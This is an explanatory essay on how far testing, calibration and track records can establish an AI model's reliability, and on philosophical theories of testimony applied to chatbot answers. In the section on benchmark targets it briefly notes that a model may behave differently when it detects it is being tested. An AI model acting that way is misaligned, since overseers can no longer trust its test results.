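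In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, the computer scientists Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that testing cannot establish extreme reliability. The most critical systems on a passenger aircraft are supposed to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of flight. By the rule above, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running at once, the testing would take more than 340 years.

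They also considered someone who begins with no opinion about how often a program fails. After t hours without a failure, she should put the chance of s more hours without one at

t / (t + s).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has about a 99% chance of surviving the next ten, but only a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand. Anyone who is confident after such a test that the program will run for a billion hours must have been nearly as confident before it. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources of that earlier confidence, including good engineering practice, experience with similar programs and using several separately written versions. They thought that these help, but not nearly enough to justify such confidence.

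Proof can sometimes go further than testing, for example by showing that a program will never try to store a number too large for its memory. But nobody can prove that a neural network recognizes every pedestrian, because nobody has defined exactly which images contain one. For most purposes this doesn't matter, since people seldom need an error rate of one in a billion. But a company that claims such a rate for an opaque model from tests alone cannot have enough evidence.

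### Easy and hard cases

A single figure for accuracy can hide large differences between cases. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time overall. It may be right about 99% of the easy nine-tenths of cases and only 59% of the hard tenth, since

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95.

In 1,000 cases it would make about 50 mistakes, 41 of them among the 100 hard ones. Its overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the hard cases. This is the same generality problem that Norman's convictions about strangers raised.

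People often turn to a model when a question is hard. A doctor who consults the model only about hard cases would find it right 59% of the time, even though its published accuracy is correct. If half of the questions she asked it were hard, it would be right 79% of the time.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, make a similar point about people who work with an AI system. Good overall results can hide failures in particular groups, so they want developers to report performance separately for each relevant group. But smaller groups give less evidence. If a model gets 59 out of 100 hard cases right, its true rate on such cases could easily be anywhere from about 49% to 68%, and dividing the hard cases further would make each estimate less precise.

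### Calibration

A model can help by attaching a confidence level to each answer. It is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If the model in the example gave 99% confidence to easy cases and 59% to hard ones, the doctor would know which answers to check.

Calibration alone is not enough, however. The same model would also be calibrated if it gave 95% confidence to every answer, because 95% of its answers are right, but the doctor could not use those scores to decide which answers to check. Similarly, a forecaster in a city where it rains on 30% of days could be perfectly calibrated by announcing a 30% chance of rain every morning.

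A common score for forecasts penalizes both faults. It squares the difference between each claim's stated probability and its outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, then averages the results. Lower scores are better. The model scores about 0.048 if it always assigns 95%, and about 0.033 if it assigns 99% or 59% as appropriate.

People also have to establish calibration from a record, and they need many cases to check high confidence. A model that is right in only 99% of the cases to which it assigns 99.9% confidence makes ten times as many errors as it should, but it still has about a 37% chance of making none in the first 100 such cases. A model that was calibrated on last year's patients may also be overconfident about this year's if the patient population has changed.

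### Changed conditions

During the Covid-19 pandemic, people began wearing masks in front of face recognition programs whose developers had tested them on bare faces. The programs had not changed, but their past records were no longer good evidence of how they would perform. Durán recommends suspending judgment about a program in such cases instead of declaring it unreliable. This is sensible, because its record is still good evidence of how it performs on bare faces.

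The change can be less obvious than a mask. Ariane 5's engineers reused navigation software that had worked well on the Ariane 4 rocket. On its first flight, in 1996, Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 had. The software tried to store a value related to that speed in a space that could hold nothing above 32,767, and the calculation failed. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. The successful Ariane 4 flights were evidence that the software worked on that rocket's path, but more of them would not have revealed the problem.

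A program's flags can also be less reliable in a new population, even if its error rates stay the same. About 730 of Wu and Zhang's photographs, or 39%, showed criminals. If their network had correctly classified 95% of the criminals and 95% of the non-criminals, about 92% of the people it flagged in the test would have been criminals. In a city where 1% of people were criminals, only about 16% of those it flagged would be, because innocent people would far outnumber criminals and produce most of the alarms.

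Using a method can change the conditions that made its predictions accurate. Durán describes a neural network that learned from hospital records to predict how dangerous pneumonia would be for a patient. It classed patients with asthma as low risk because they had done well in the records, probably because hospitals had treated them more intensively. If doctors had used the prediction to send such patients home, they would have removed the treatment that made it true.

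### When the test becomes the target

A good score is weaker evidence if people chose the method because of that score. Suppose a developer tests 100 models on the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and every model answers at random. There is about an 83% chance that at least one of them gets 61 or more right. If the developer keeps only the best one, its score will seem better than chance, but it will get only about half of any new questions right.

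When developers repeatedly adjust a good model until its score on one test stops improving, some of the gain will be real and some will come from quirks of the test. The standard precaution is to set some questions aside and use them only once, at the end. This fails if the questions have already appeared in the model's training data, because the model may then be repeating answers instead of working them out. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

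Test scores are still worth considering. A developer who reports how many versions she tried, and then tests the final one on questions written after training ended, has largely dealt with the problem. The best evidence comes from questions whose answers nobody could have known when the model answered them.

### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting is an example. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center began using an AI model from Google DeepMind. Conventional models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere, but this one learned to forecast from past weather and storms.

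In a preliminary analysis of the 2025 Atlantic season, Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami found that the DeepMind model's five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by about 165 nautical miles on average. The main US physics-based model missed by about 360.

This record is unusually informative. Forecasters receive each forecast before anyone knows the outcome, so the model cannot have learned the answer in training. They then track the storm with satellites, aircraft and other observations that don't depend on the model. Different models forecast the same storms at the same times, so none can score better because its storms were easier to forecast. The error is a distance, which gives more information than whether the forecast was right or wrong.

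The record contains less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, though. A model produces a new forecast every few hours, and if it gets the winds steering a storm wrong on Monday morning, it will probably get them wrong that afternoon too. The 2025 Atlantic season had thirteen named storms, some of which lasted less than five days, so hundreds of forecasts are closer to a dozen independent trials. Still, such a large advantage on the same storms is hard to attribute to luck.

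The model's success also counts against one of Durán's claims. He argues that an algorithm that analyzes data without any scientific theory built into it is unlikely to deserve scientific credit, however accurate it is. He allows an exception when scientists assess the outputs afterward against what they already know, and the hurricane center does this with every storm. Still, the DeepMind model forecast the storms' paths better than the main US model, which had far more physics built into it. A record this direct should outweigh a general preference for methods that embody a theory.

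A model with a low average error can still occasionally make a very large one, and a single season includes few storms of any unusual kind. The model's record is much weaker evidence for a storm stronger than almost any in its training data, and forecasters then have good reason to compare the model with others that solve the physical equations.

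## Believing what others say

Most people who rely on hurricane forecasts have never checked them against the storms. They trust the forecasts because somebody said they are good. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for a statement that someone offers as true and from which a hearer may learn that it is true. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018) counts newspaper reports, a doctor's diagnosis and a stranger's directions as examples.

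A person who gave up every belief that depends on someone else's word would lose nearly all of history and geography, most of science and their own date of birth. Even measuring the temperature outside usually means trusting the manufacturer that the thermometer is accurate. Scientists rely on each other in the same way. In 2015 two teams of physicists published a joint estimate of the mass of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in a paper with more than 5,000 authors, none of whom could have checked more than a small part of the work.

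Nearly all philosophers agree that people can learn from testimony, but they disagree about what makes believing it reasonable. Reductionists hold that trust in testimony needs support from other evidence, such as the hearer's experience of how often people are right. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer can reasonably believe a speaker without such evidence, unless there is reason for doubt.

### Hume and Reid

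Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that people learn to trust witnesses from experience, as they learn any other regularity, such as that fire consumes wood. Nothing in a report itself connects it with the event, but people have seen that events usually match what witnesses say. They have also found that others mostly remember well, are inclined to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying. Without that experience, Hume thought, nobody would have any confidence in testimony.

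Because this trust comes from experience, it should vary with experience. Hume says we doubt witnesses when they contradict each other, are few in number or of doubtful character, stand to gain from what they say, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. The subject also matters, because people enjoy spreading some kinds of news. Hume observes that when two young people of equal rank in a country town meet twice, the whole neighborhood says they are engaged. A sensible person waits for better evidence before believing such a report.

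Hume's fellow Scot Thomas Reid took the opposite view. In a work of 1764 that now forms part of *The Philosophy of Reid*, he proposed that human nature contains two matching principles. The principle of veracity is a tendency to speak the truth, which he thought so strong that even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. The principle of credulity is a tendency to believe what others say. His main argument for the second runs roughly like this:

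1. If people trusted testimony because of experience and reasoning, their trust would grow as their experience grew.
2. Young children, who have the least experience, would then trust others least.
3. In fact children trust others without limit until they meet with deceit, and experience makes them more cautious.
4. So trust in testimony does not come from experience and reasoning.

Reid also compared testimony with perception. Someone who touches a table has a certain sensation and immediately believes something hard is there, without inferring it from past cases. He thought hearers move from words to belief in much the same way. People could not have started trusting each other because of a promise to be honest, since anyone who relies on a promise already trusts the speaker's word.

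Reid is probably right that children trust by instinct, but Hume could accept this and still say that only experience justifies trust in an adult. Reid's better argument is that most people could not find reasons to believe a thousandth of what others tell them, so a person who demanded reasons each time would learn very little. Reid and Hume disagree less about adults than their best-known statements suggest, since Reid also says that experience limits how readily we believe others, and that testimony can become far stronger than it is by nature when the witnesses are numerous, of good character and disinterested.

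### Can anyone check testimony without relying on it?

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady made the best-known modern attack on Hume in *Testimony* (1992). Hume says that "our" experience shows that testimony is reliable. If "our" experience means everyone's combined experience, each person knows nearly all of it from testimony, so the argument is circular. If it means one person's own experience, she has checked far too few reports to support such a broad conclusion. For example, she has probably never seen a birth certificate being filled in or an atom being split.

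Asking other people does not help establish whether someone's word can be trusted, because their answers need checking too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of someone who uses Bill's word to confirm what Alice said, and Carly's word to confirm that Bill is honest. This person must eventually rely on Alice or Bill again, or keep finding new people forever.

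Coady also argued that testimony could not have turned out to be generally unreliable. Visitors to Mars would have to understand Martians' statements before they could discover that those statements matched the facts no more often than chance. But they could hardly learn the Martian word for "tree" unless Martians mostly used it when there were trees about. According to *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony*, which defends Hume, Coady drew on the philosophers Donald Davidson and Ludwig Wittgenstein for this argument.

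The Martian argument supports less than Coady wanted. Martians could speak truly about trees and the weather, which would be enough for visitors to learn the language, but falsely about medicine and history. The circularity argument is more troubling, but a reductionist has a partial answer to it. *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony* argues that people gain knowledge of human nature from observing testimony, and that this knowledge justifies their trust. A woman who has seen how people behave with and without a reason to lie can apply this knowledge to reports about atoms that she could never check. But she learns more from it about whether the speaker is honest than about whether he is right.

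Another difficulty for Hume is that testimony is too varied to have one level of reliability. People are very good at reporting what music they like and much worse at reporting on politics. This is the generality problem again, since the hearer has to decide which class a report belongs to.

### Monitoring the speaker

Elizabeth Fricker avoids these problems by giving up the claim about testimony in general. Her view, local reductionism, is that a hearer needs grounds for trusting a particular speaker on a particular subject and occasion. In a chapter of *Knowing from Words*, Fricker (1994) argues against a presumptive right to believe speakers. Defenders of this right often say hearers need it because they usually cannot independently confirm that a speaker is trustworthy. Fricker replies that they often can. She thinks hearers should monitor speakers for signs of dishonesty or incompetence,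 and that anyone who does not is gullible.

Critics have raised three main objections:

- A three-year-old has not checked enough of her parents' statements to have grounds for trusting them, yet she surely learns from them. Fricker accepts this and applies her requirement only to adults.
- A traveler in an unfamiliar country asks a stranger the way to her hotel. She knows nothing about him, but it seems reasonable to believe his answer. A local reductionist can say that she knows something about the situation. People usually know their own streets, and few gain anything by misdirecting tourists.
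- People are bad at spotting lies.

The third objection has good evidence behind it. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of many experiments and found that people correctly identified 61% of truthful statements and 47% of lies. Suppose that 95% of what a woman hears is honest, and that she believes only the speakers who strike her as honest. If she does as well as the average person in those experiments, about 95.6% of the statements she believes will be honest. That is a tiny improvement over believing everyone, and she will have rejected 39% of the honest statements to get it.

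This counts heavily against monitoring people's manner, but not against all monitoring. Participants in such experiments usually knew little about the speakers or their motives. Outside the laboratory, a used-car buyer knows that the seller wants to sell the car, and she may have heard other sellers describe worse cars in the same words. Fricker's requirement is most plausible when it concerns this kind of knowledge.

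Non-reductionists have their own problem cases. In Jennifer Lackey's example, Sam sees an alien drop a book in a forest. It looks like a diary in English, and its first page says that tigers have eaten some of the alien's companions. Sam has no evidence that the diary is wrong, so if trust is reasonable by default, he should apparently believe it. But aliens might think it polite to lie, or their diaries might be what we call science fiction. Their language might even look like English but use "not" to affirm things.

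Perrine, in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*, replies that Sam does have a defeater. As an adult, he knows many ways in which testimony can go wrong and that he has no experience of aliens. If he had found the diary without seeing who dropped it, he could have learned from it. This reply preserves the default, but it also shows that the default seldom settles what an adult should believe. If Sam's knowledge of how testimony goes wrong is enough to make him doubt an alien, then his trust in a person probably depends in large part on his knowledge of how people behave.

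Lackey's own view takes something from each side. It requires the speaker to be reliable and the hearer to have enough reason for trust that believing the speaker is not irrational. That reason need not justify the belief on its own.

### Burge's acceptance principle

Tyler Burge made the most ambitious case for trusting by default in *Content Preservation* (1993). Its acceptance principle, which underlies his later argument about computer proofs, is that people are entitled to accept something that they understand and that a source presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) identifies two default entitlements that the argument needs. A hearer may rely on her understanding of what someone said and on the source's rationality.

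Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, sets out Burge's reasoning, which in outline is this:

1. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because only a being that uses reasons can express such thoughts.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because rational beings form mostly true beliefs and do not make assertions about matters on which they are incompetent.
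3. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth.
4. So a hearer who has no stronger reason for doubt is entitled to accept it.

None of these steps relies on observing how often people tell the truth. Burge therefore held that the principle has an a priori basis in the nature of reason, and would apply to a rational Martian as much as to a neighbor.

The obvious gap in this argument is that lying can be rational. Burge answered that reason has a function of presenting the truth, regardless of anyone's personal interests. A liar may be doing what is best for herself, but she is not fully rational because she is working against this function. A hearer may presume that the speaker's reason is working as it should unless there are special grounds to suspect a lie.

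Graham agrees with the acceptance principle but doubts that Burge has given it an a priori basis. He points out that things often fail to perform their function. Hardly any sperm fertilize an egg, for example, though that is their function. Speakers also learn much of what they report through perception, so testimony cannot be reliable a priori unless perception is, and by 2003 Burge himself no longer thought that perception had to be. Finally, Graham argues that reason may have the function of giving a person true beliefs without having the function of passing them on to others, whereas Burge treats these as one function.

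This last doubt seems the most damaging. A buyer who lies about the most she would pay for a house may be acting badly, but it is hard to find a mistake in her reasoning. If hearers can presume that speakers are honest, that presumption more likely rests on a feature of human nature, such as Reid's principle of veracity or Hume's sense of shame, than on reason itself.

Burge has also withdrawn part of his original position. Graham (2018) explains in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* that Burge held in 1993 that a hearer could sometimes gain a priori knowledge, for example that N is prime, from a speaker who knew it a priori. By 2011 Burge had concluded that a hearer's justification is always empirical, because she has to perceive what the speaker says. He kept the claim that testimony has an a priori basis for its reliability in normal conditions.

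### Improbable reports

On either view, a hearer can have good reason to doubt an honest and competent speaker when the report is very improbable. The Romans had a saying that they would not believe such a story even if Cato, who was famous for his integrity, told it. Hume adds the case of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost because he had only ever seen liquid water. Hume thinks the prince reasoned correctly in asking for very strong testimony, although the reports were true.

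Suppose an event happens in one case out of a million, and a witness reports it in 99% of the cases where it happens and 1% of the cases where it doesn't. In 100 million cases, the event will happen 100 times, and the witness will report it 99 of those times. The witness will also report it in 999,999 of the 99,999,900 cases where it doesn't happen. Only about 1 in 10,000 of the reports is true.

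The witness's report is strong evidence, because it makes the event 99 times as probable, but the event was so improbable beforehand that it remains unlikely. It would be more likely than not only if the witness gave a false report in less than about one case in a million, or if several independent witnesses agreed.

Hume's maxim is that testimony can establish a miracle only if the falsehood of the testimony would be even more miraculous. In terms of probability, a report makes an event more likely than not only if a true report of it was more probable beforehand than a false one. This is true of any event. Its force against miracles depends on how improbable they are to begin with, and Hume's opponents would not accept his estimate.

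Hume thought testimony could sometimes establish an astonishing event. If writers in every language agreed that the whole earth had gone dark for eight days in January 1600, and travelers found the same tradition everywhere, he would accept it and look for the cause. But if all English historians agreed that Queen Elizabeth had died, been buried for a month and then ruled for three more years, he would conclude that somebody had faked her death. He considered trickery common enough to explain almost any such report.

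In 1767, the Welsh philosopher Richard Price argued against Hume with the example of a lottery, which seems to refute this way of thinking. If it has a million tickets, the chance that number 482,917 will win is one in a million. Yet when a newspaper prints that number as the winner, readers believe it, and they are right to, even if the paper is no more accurate than the witness above.

The difference lies in how many ways there are to be wrong. Suppose the paper prints the wrong number 1% of the time, and every wrong number is equally likely. Then

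- the chance that 482,917 wins and the paper prints it is 0.99 × 1/1,000,000, and
- the chance that another number wins and the paper prints 482,917 by mistake is 0.01 × 1/1,000,000.

A correct report of this number is 99 times as likely as a mistaken one, so the report is 99% likely to be true. The paper's mistakes are spread over all the other numbers, so very few of them are reports of this one. But the witness had only one event to report, so every mistaken report was a report of that event.

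The same reasoning shows when to doubt a report about a lottery. Suppose that one losing ticket holder in 10,000 falsely says she has won, as a joke or because she misread her ticket. If each of the million tickets has a different holder, there will be about 100 false claims and one true one, so a stranger's claim that her ticket won is only about 1% likely to be true. The newspaper's report of the same number would still deserve belief, because its mistakes and lies could name any number, while hers would all favor her own.

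### Does a speaker's assurance add anything?

So far we have treated testimony as evidence, like a footprint or a thermometer reading. Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think this misses what is special about testimony. When a friend tells someone that the ice cream shop is open, she also takes responsibility for the truth of what she says and invites him to trust her. On this assurance view, her taking responsibility is at least part of what justifies his belief.

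In Hinchman's account of telling, the speaker intends to give the hearer a reason to believe something. She also intends him to recognize that intention and to gain the reason by recognizing it. Supporters argue that such a reason cannot be evidence. A fingerprint left by accident is still evidence that someone was in the shop, but nobody can give an assurance by accident.

Lackey objects with a case of eavesdropping. Evelyn overhears the friend say that the shop is open. The friend has not told her anything or given her any assurance. But suppose Evelyn knows as much about the friend as the intended hearer does, and is just as good at judging what people say. It is hard to see why his belief should be better justified than hers.

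In *Learning from Words* (2008), Lackey turned this into a dilemma. If an assurance justifies a belief without making it more likely to be true, it is unclear what sort of justification it provides, since an unreliable speaker could supply it as easily as a reliable one. If an assurance justifies a belief because people who give assurances tend to be right, then it is evidence, and Evelyn has that evidence too.

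The objection seems right about belief. A speaker who stakes her reputation on a claim may well be more reliable, because she has more to lose if it is false, but an eavesdropper can take this into account too. The assurance does explain why, if the shop turns out to be closed, the man the friend spoke to can complain that she let him down and Evelyn cannot.

The theory also seems to require too much of hearers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most children cannot recognize intentions about other people's intentions until they are five or six, and some autistic people develop this ability much later. Before then, they can still learn from what their parents tell them.

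### Must the speaker know it?

On the transmission view, a hearer can gain knowledge from a speaker's word only if the speaker has that knowledge. Its supporters compare testimony with memory, arguing that a speaker cannot pass on knowledge she lacks, just as nobody can remember something they never knew.

Lackey tests this with Stella, a creationist teacher who does not believe that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella has read the textbooks on evolution, however, and she teaches the claim to her fourth-grade biology class, who believe her. The example assumes that the claim is true. Stella does not know it, because she does not believe it, yet the children seem to learn it from her.

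A defender of the transmission view can reasonably say that the knowledge comes from the scientists who wrote the textbooks, and that Stella only relays it. This reply would not work if Stella had found some fossils herself and correctly worked out what they show, but her faith kept her from believing it. If she then taught it to the class because she thought she should teach what the evidence supports, the children would be the first people to know it.

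In both versions, the reliability of Stella's statements depends on why she makes them. If she always follows the textbook or the evidence, her statements are as reliable as what she follows, whatever she privately believes. If she left out or altered the parts she disliked, she would be a much weaker source for the children, even when she happened to say something true. Lackey concludes that a hearer learns from a speaker's words, so the words have to be reliable but the speaker's beliefs do not.

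A second case of Lackey's concerns justification. An eye doctor tells Persia that his drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. He is usually right, but this time the drops have no effect. She ignores him, sees a badger in the parking lot and later tells her friend Fred about it. Persia's belief isn't justified, because she has no good reason to dismiss the doctor's warning. Fred has never heard of the warning and knows that she is a good witness, so his belief seems justified even though it depends entirely on hers.

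A speaker's knowledge is also not enough to give the listener knowledge. Suppose Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said, however absurd. Kevin, who knows he is moving to Brooklyn, tells Quinn so. Lackey denies that Quinn thereby knows it, because no amount of evidence that Kevin was lying or joking would have changed Quinn's mind.

Some philosophers hold that a hearer inherits the speaker's own evidence. On this view, if a mathematician proves a theorem and tells a friend that it is true, the friend's belief is based on the proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with this view. Two detectives, Dell and Doris, each say that exactly one person robbed a restaurant. Dell has excellent evidence that it was Steph alone, and Doris has excellent evidence that it was Seth alone. Someone who hears from both only that there was one thief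 has good reason to believe it. If she had inherited both detectives' evidence, it would conflict, and she would no longer have good reason to believe there was only one thief.

Her evidence is that two competent detectives agree. That evidence would weaken if she learned that they suspect different people, since at least one of them must have made a mistake. So a hearer can be justified in a belief partly because of what a speaker left out, which is a good reason to ask experts how they reached their conclusions.

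### Choosing between experts

Asking for reasons is less useful when the hearer cannot follow them. Suppose a homeowner who knows no engineering finds a crack in her wall. One engineer says the foundations are failing, and another says the crack is harmless. Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) describes five kinds of evidence that a novice can use in this kind of case.

A layperson listening to two engineers argue may not understand their claims about soil and loads, but she can notice that one answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because she is using the debate as a sign of expertise instead of judging the arguments themselves. This can mislead her because debating is a separate skill from engineering. A smooth and confident engineer may have had more practice talking to customers, and a careful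 one may hesitate because the question is hard.

She can also ask more engineers and see which side most of them take. But if ten of them learned about cracks from the same teacher and would repeat whatever he said, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his opinion. Goldman compares such people to a guru's followers. A novice often can't tell how much the experts on one side have thought for themselves.

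Degrees, licenses and professional awards show what other experts think of the two engineers. They are easy to look up, and they rule out many people who know nothing about the subject. They are less useful for choosing between two qualified engineers who disagree. Astrologers can award diplomas too, so the novice must also decide whether the people who grant the qualifications are competent.

The fourth kind of evidence concerns interests and biases. If the first engineer's firm sells foundation repairs, the homeowner has a reason to discount his warning. The effect of interests can be large. Friedberg and colleagues reported in 1999 that among economic studies of new cancer drugs, 5% of those funded by drug companies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 38% of those funded by nonprofits. But the foundations may still be failing. Both engineers may also have interests, or everyone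 in the profession may share a bias that comparing its members would not reveal.

Goldman thought that past track records might be the novice's best evidence. He argued that she can use them even if she could not judge the experts' claims when they were made, because many such claims become easy to check with time. A novice cannot calculate when an eclipse will happen, but if an astronomer predicts one for a certain minute, she can go outside and look. In the same way, the homeowner can find out whether the houses that each engineer called safe ten years ago are still standing.

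Such records are often short. If two engineers are each right 80% of the time, their scores on ten separate cases will differ by two or more about 39% of the time, so a record of nine against seven is weak evidence that one is better. An engineer may also choose which cases to mention, or have had easier ones. And no novice can ever check some of the things experts say, such as their explanations of why the Roman Empire fell, so there she has only the other four kinds of evidence.

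## Whether a machine's answer is testimony

A woman who wants to know how cold it is outside can read a thermometer or phone a friend who is out walking. If she reads the thermometer, the quality of her belief depends on her own grounds for relying on it, such as its past readings or its manufacturer's reputation. If she asks the friend, it also depends on how he found out. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg drew this contrast, which Freiman and Miller (2020) discuss in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*

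A chatbot is a machine, like a thermometer, but it answers in sentences, as a friend does. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, compares asking a friend who the 39th US president was with asking ChatGPT. If both answer "Jimmy Carter", the two cases look very similar to the person asking.

### What each theory requires of a speaker

On the transmission view, a speaker can pass on only what she knows, so she must believe what she says. Many philosophers also require her to intend to inform someone. Freiman (2024) mentions an awkward case for this requirement in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*. Readers learn from Sylvia Plath's diaries, although she did not directly intend anyone to read them.

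Jennifer Lackey counts a statement as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information, or if a hearer can reasonably take it to do so. A chatbot's answer seems to meet the second condition. But Lackey also holds that only persons testify, because only they have intentions, desires and motives. The philosopher Billy Wheeler finds this hard to reconcile with her example of the creationist teacher. If the teacher can testify to something she doesn't believe, it is unclear why a machine without beliefs could not.

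Goldberg and Elizabeth Fricker count a statement as testimony only if the speaker is responsible for its truth. Goldberg says that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program, not the computer.

| What the speaker must have | Thermometer | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | No | Probably not, though some philosophers disagree |
| Intention to inform | No | Probably not, though some philosophers disagree |
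| Responsibility for the claim | No | No, though its makers may have some |
| Reliable statements | Makes no statements | Yes, on subjects where it is usually right |

Marsili argues in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI* that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, and that this explains why people feel both that chatbots assert things and that they don't. He does not choose between these conceptions.

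### Machine outputs as instrument readings

Ernest Sosa would treat the friend much like the thermometer. He regards language as an instrument, and thinks people learn from testimony, as they do from thermometers, because it reliably indicates the truth. Freiman and Miller object that people say too many false things for this to be right. They add that no instrument is perfectly reliable either. Even the standard second is a weighted average of several atomic clocks that tick at slightly different rates. Iizuka answers this last point well by noting that someone who sees 1:55:06 on a clock usually comes to believe only that it is about 1:55, so a small error does no harm.

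A better reason to doubt that a chatbot is an ordinary instrument is that its answers depend on what people wrote. A fuel gauge's needle drops because the fuel does, but Carter's presidency affects ChatGPT's answer only through texts by people who knew, or thought they knew, who was president. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that language models inherit the products of testimony without a speaker's standing. This history supports their answers only if the corrections people made to each other's claims survived training. The paper predicts that training preserves the general features of a practice better than exact wording or who said what. If so, a model working from memory should be weakest on quotations and attributions.

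Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach the instrument view from the idea of responsibility. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Only someone who can be responsible for a claim can assert it.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for anything.
3. So machines cannot assert claims, and their outputs are not testimony.
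4. So either a human being vouches for a machine's output or the output is worthless as evidence.

Step 4 seems too strong, because Sparrow and Flenady's own example counts against it. The example, which comes from Brandom, is a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. The parrot doesn't grasp that red things are colored or that they aren't green, so it makes no judgment. But Sparrow and Flenady accept that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor. The squawk is therefore evidence, even if nobody vouches for the parrot. Their argument is stronger as an account of who must answer for a mistake. A doctor who passes on a program's false diagnosis can't escape responsibility by saying that the program produced it.

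### Machine outputs as testimony, or nearly

Christopher Green argues that machine testimony is testimony. When a traveler hears over a loudspeaker that her flight leaves from gate 12, she understands the sentence, believes it and has the same experience whether an employee or a computer produced it. Green sees no reason to put the computer's announcement in a separate category. Fricker calls such announcements "fake testimony", but she agrees that learning a computer produced the announcement would not undermine the traveler's belief.

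Goldberg points out that a thermometer's makers may vouch for it in general, but nobody vouches for the particular reading of 38.2°C that a father gets when he takes his daughter's temperature. Freiman and Miller reply with a story about a policeman who wonders how his wife is. He asks a paperboy, who asks a woman on a balcony, who shouts to a neighbor, who shouts to the wife. Her answer, "I'm fine," comes back along the same chain. The people in between are responsible only for relaying it correctly, yet the policeman still learns from testimony.

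This reply works for the gate announcement, because someone at the airport assigned the gate. It works less well for a chatbot. The policeman's chain begins with a person who knows how she is, but nobody is at the start of the chain when a chatbot invents a court case.

Freiman and Miller themselves take a middle position. They call a machine's output quasi-testimony if

- the machine's makers designed it to produce output that seems enough like testimony to the people who receive it, and
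- the output conforms to a norm similar to the one that would govern testimony in the same setting.

Gate announcements and the date stamped on a photograph qualify as testimony, but a brain scan doesn't because it is not in language. Some philosophers also require that the machine be capable of insincerity. A machine could plausibly meet this requirement, since a call center can program its system to give callers a false place in the queue. But the requirement would exclude simple gate announcements, so Freiman and Miller reject it.

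Freiman and Miller called machine output "quasi-testimony" because of four differences between people and the machines of 2020. Machines did not make playful assertions, could not leave their scripts, had no moral worth, and made errors no person would make, such as charging a driver $81 billion for a tank of gas. Current language models joke and change subject easily, so the first two differences have largely disappeared. Freiman and Miller expected to have to rethink the idea if machines changed in such ways. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* goes further and argues that because machines can deceive, quasi-testimony is an unnecessary category.

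Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, offers a different middle position. He thinks chatbot outputs are literally meaningless, but that users treat them as meaningful in a kind of make-believe. People can still learn about the world this way, much as they can from scientific instruments.

### A third kind of source, or only a model

Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, proposes a third category, technology-based beliefs, whose source is not human, as with instruments, but whose content comes in sentences, as with testimony. Iizuka objects that this doesn't tell anyone when such a belief is justified, and prefers to classify beliefs by how people treat the output. A person treats a chatbot as a testifier if she simply believes its answer, and as an instrument if she uses a book title it gives her only as a clue about what to search for. People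 can treat each other as instruments too. For example, when a friend who is always late says "I'll be there at eight", the host may expect him at half past eight.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new categories help much. Renaming the outputs of two AI systems doesn't help someone choose between them on an unfamiliar subject. New definitions can also leave out interesting cases. Freiman's "AI-testimony", for example, requires that no human be directly involved in producing and delivering the output. Bell imagines a student who generates several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union and submits one. The professor recognizes it as machine-written and still learns something from it, but it might not count as AI-testimony because the student selected it.

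Bell suggests treating AI systems as if they were testifiers, without claiming that they are. Scientists reason in a similar way when they use one system as a model of another. A conclusion about human speakers carries over to machines if

- the machine resembles the speaker in certain features,
- those features are what make the conclusion true of the speaker, and
- no known difference between them breaks the connection.

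An expert's track record matters because it indicates how likely she is to be right, and this doesn't depend on her having beliefs or intentions. So a novice can compare two AI systems by their records too. But human testimony is little help as a model for questions about how a system's training affects its reliability, since people have nothing comparable. Using testimony as a model still seems the most useful of the positions, because it makes people ask which similarities matter for the question at hand.

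### Whether a default right to believe applies

The main practical question is whether people may believe a machine without evidence of its reliability, as non-reductionists say they may believe a person. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that users already treat chatbots as informants by default in ordinary conversation. Users argue with chatbots, complain about evasive replies and cite the answers they get, but these habits don't show that their trust is reasonable.

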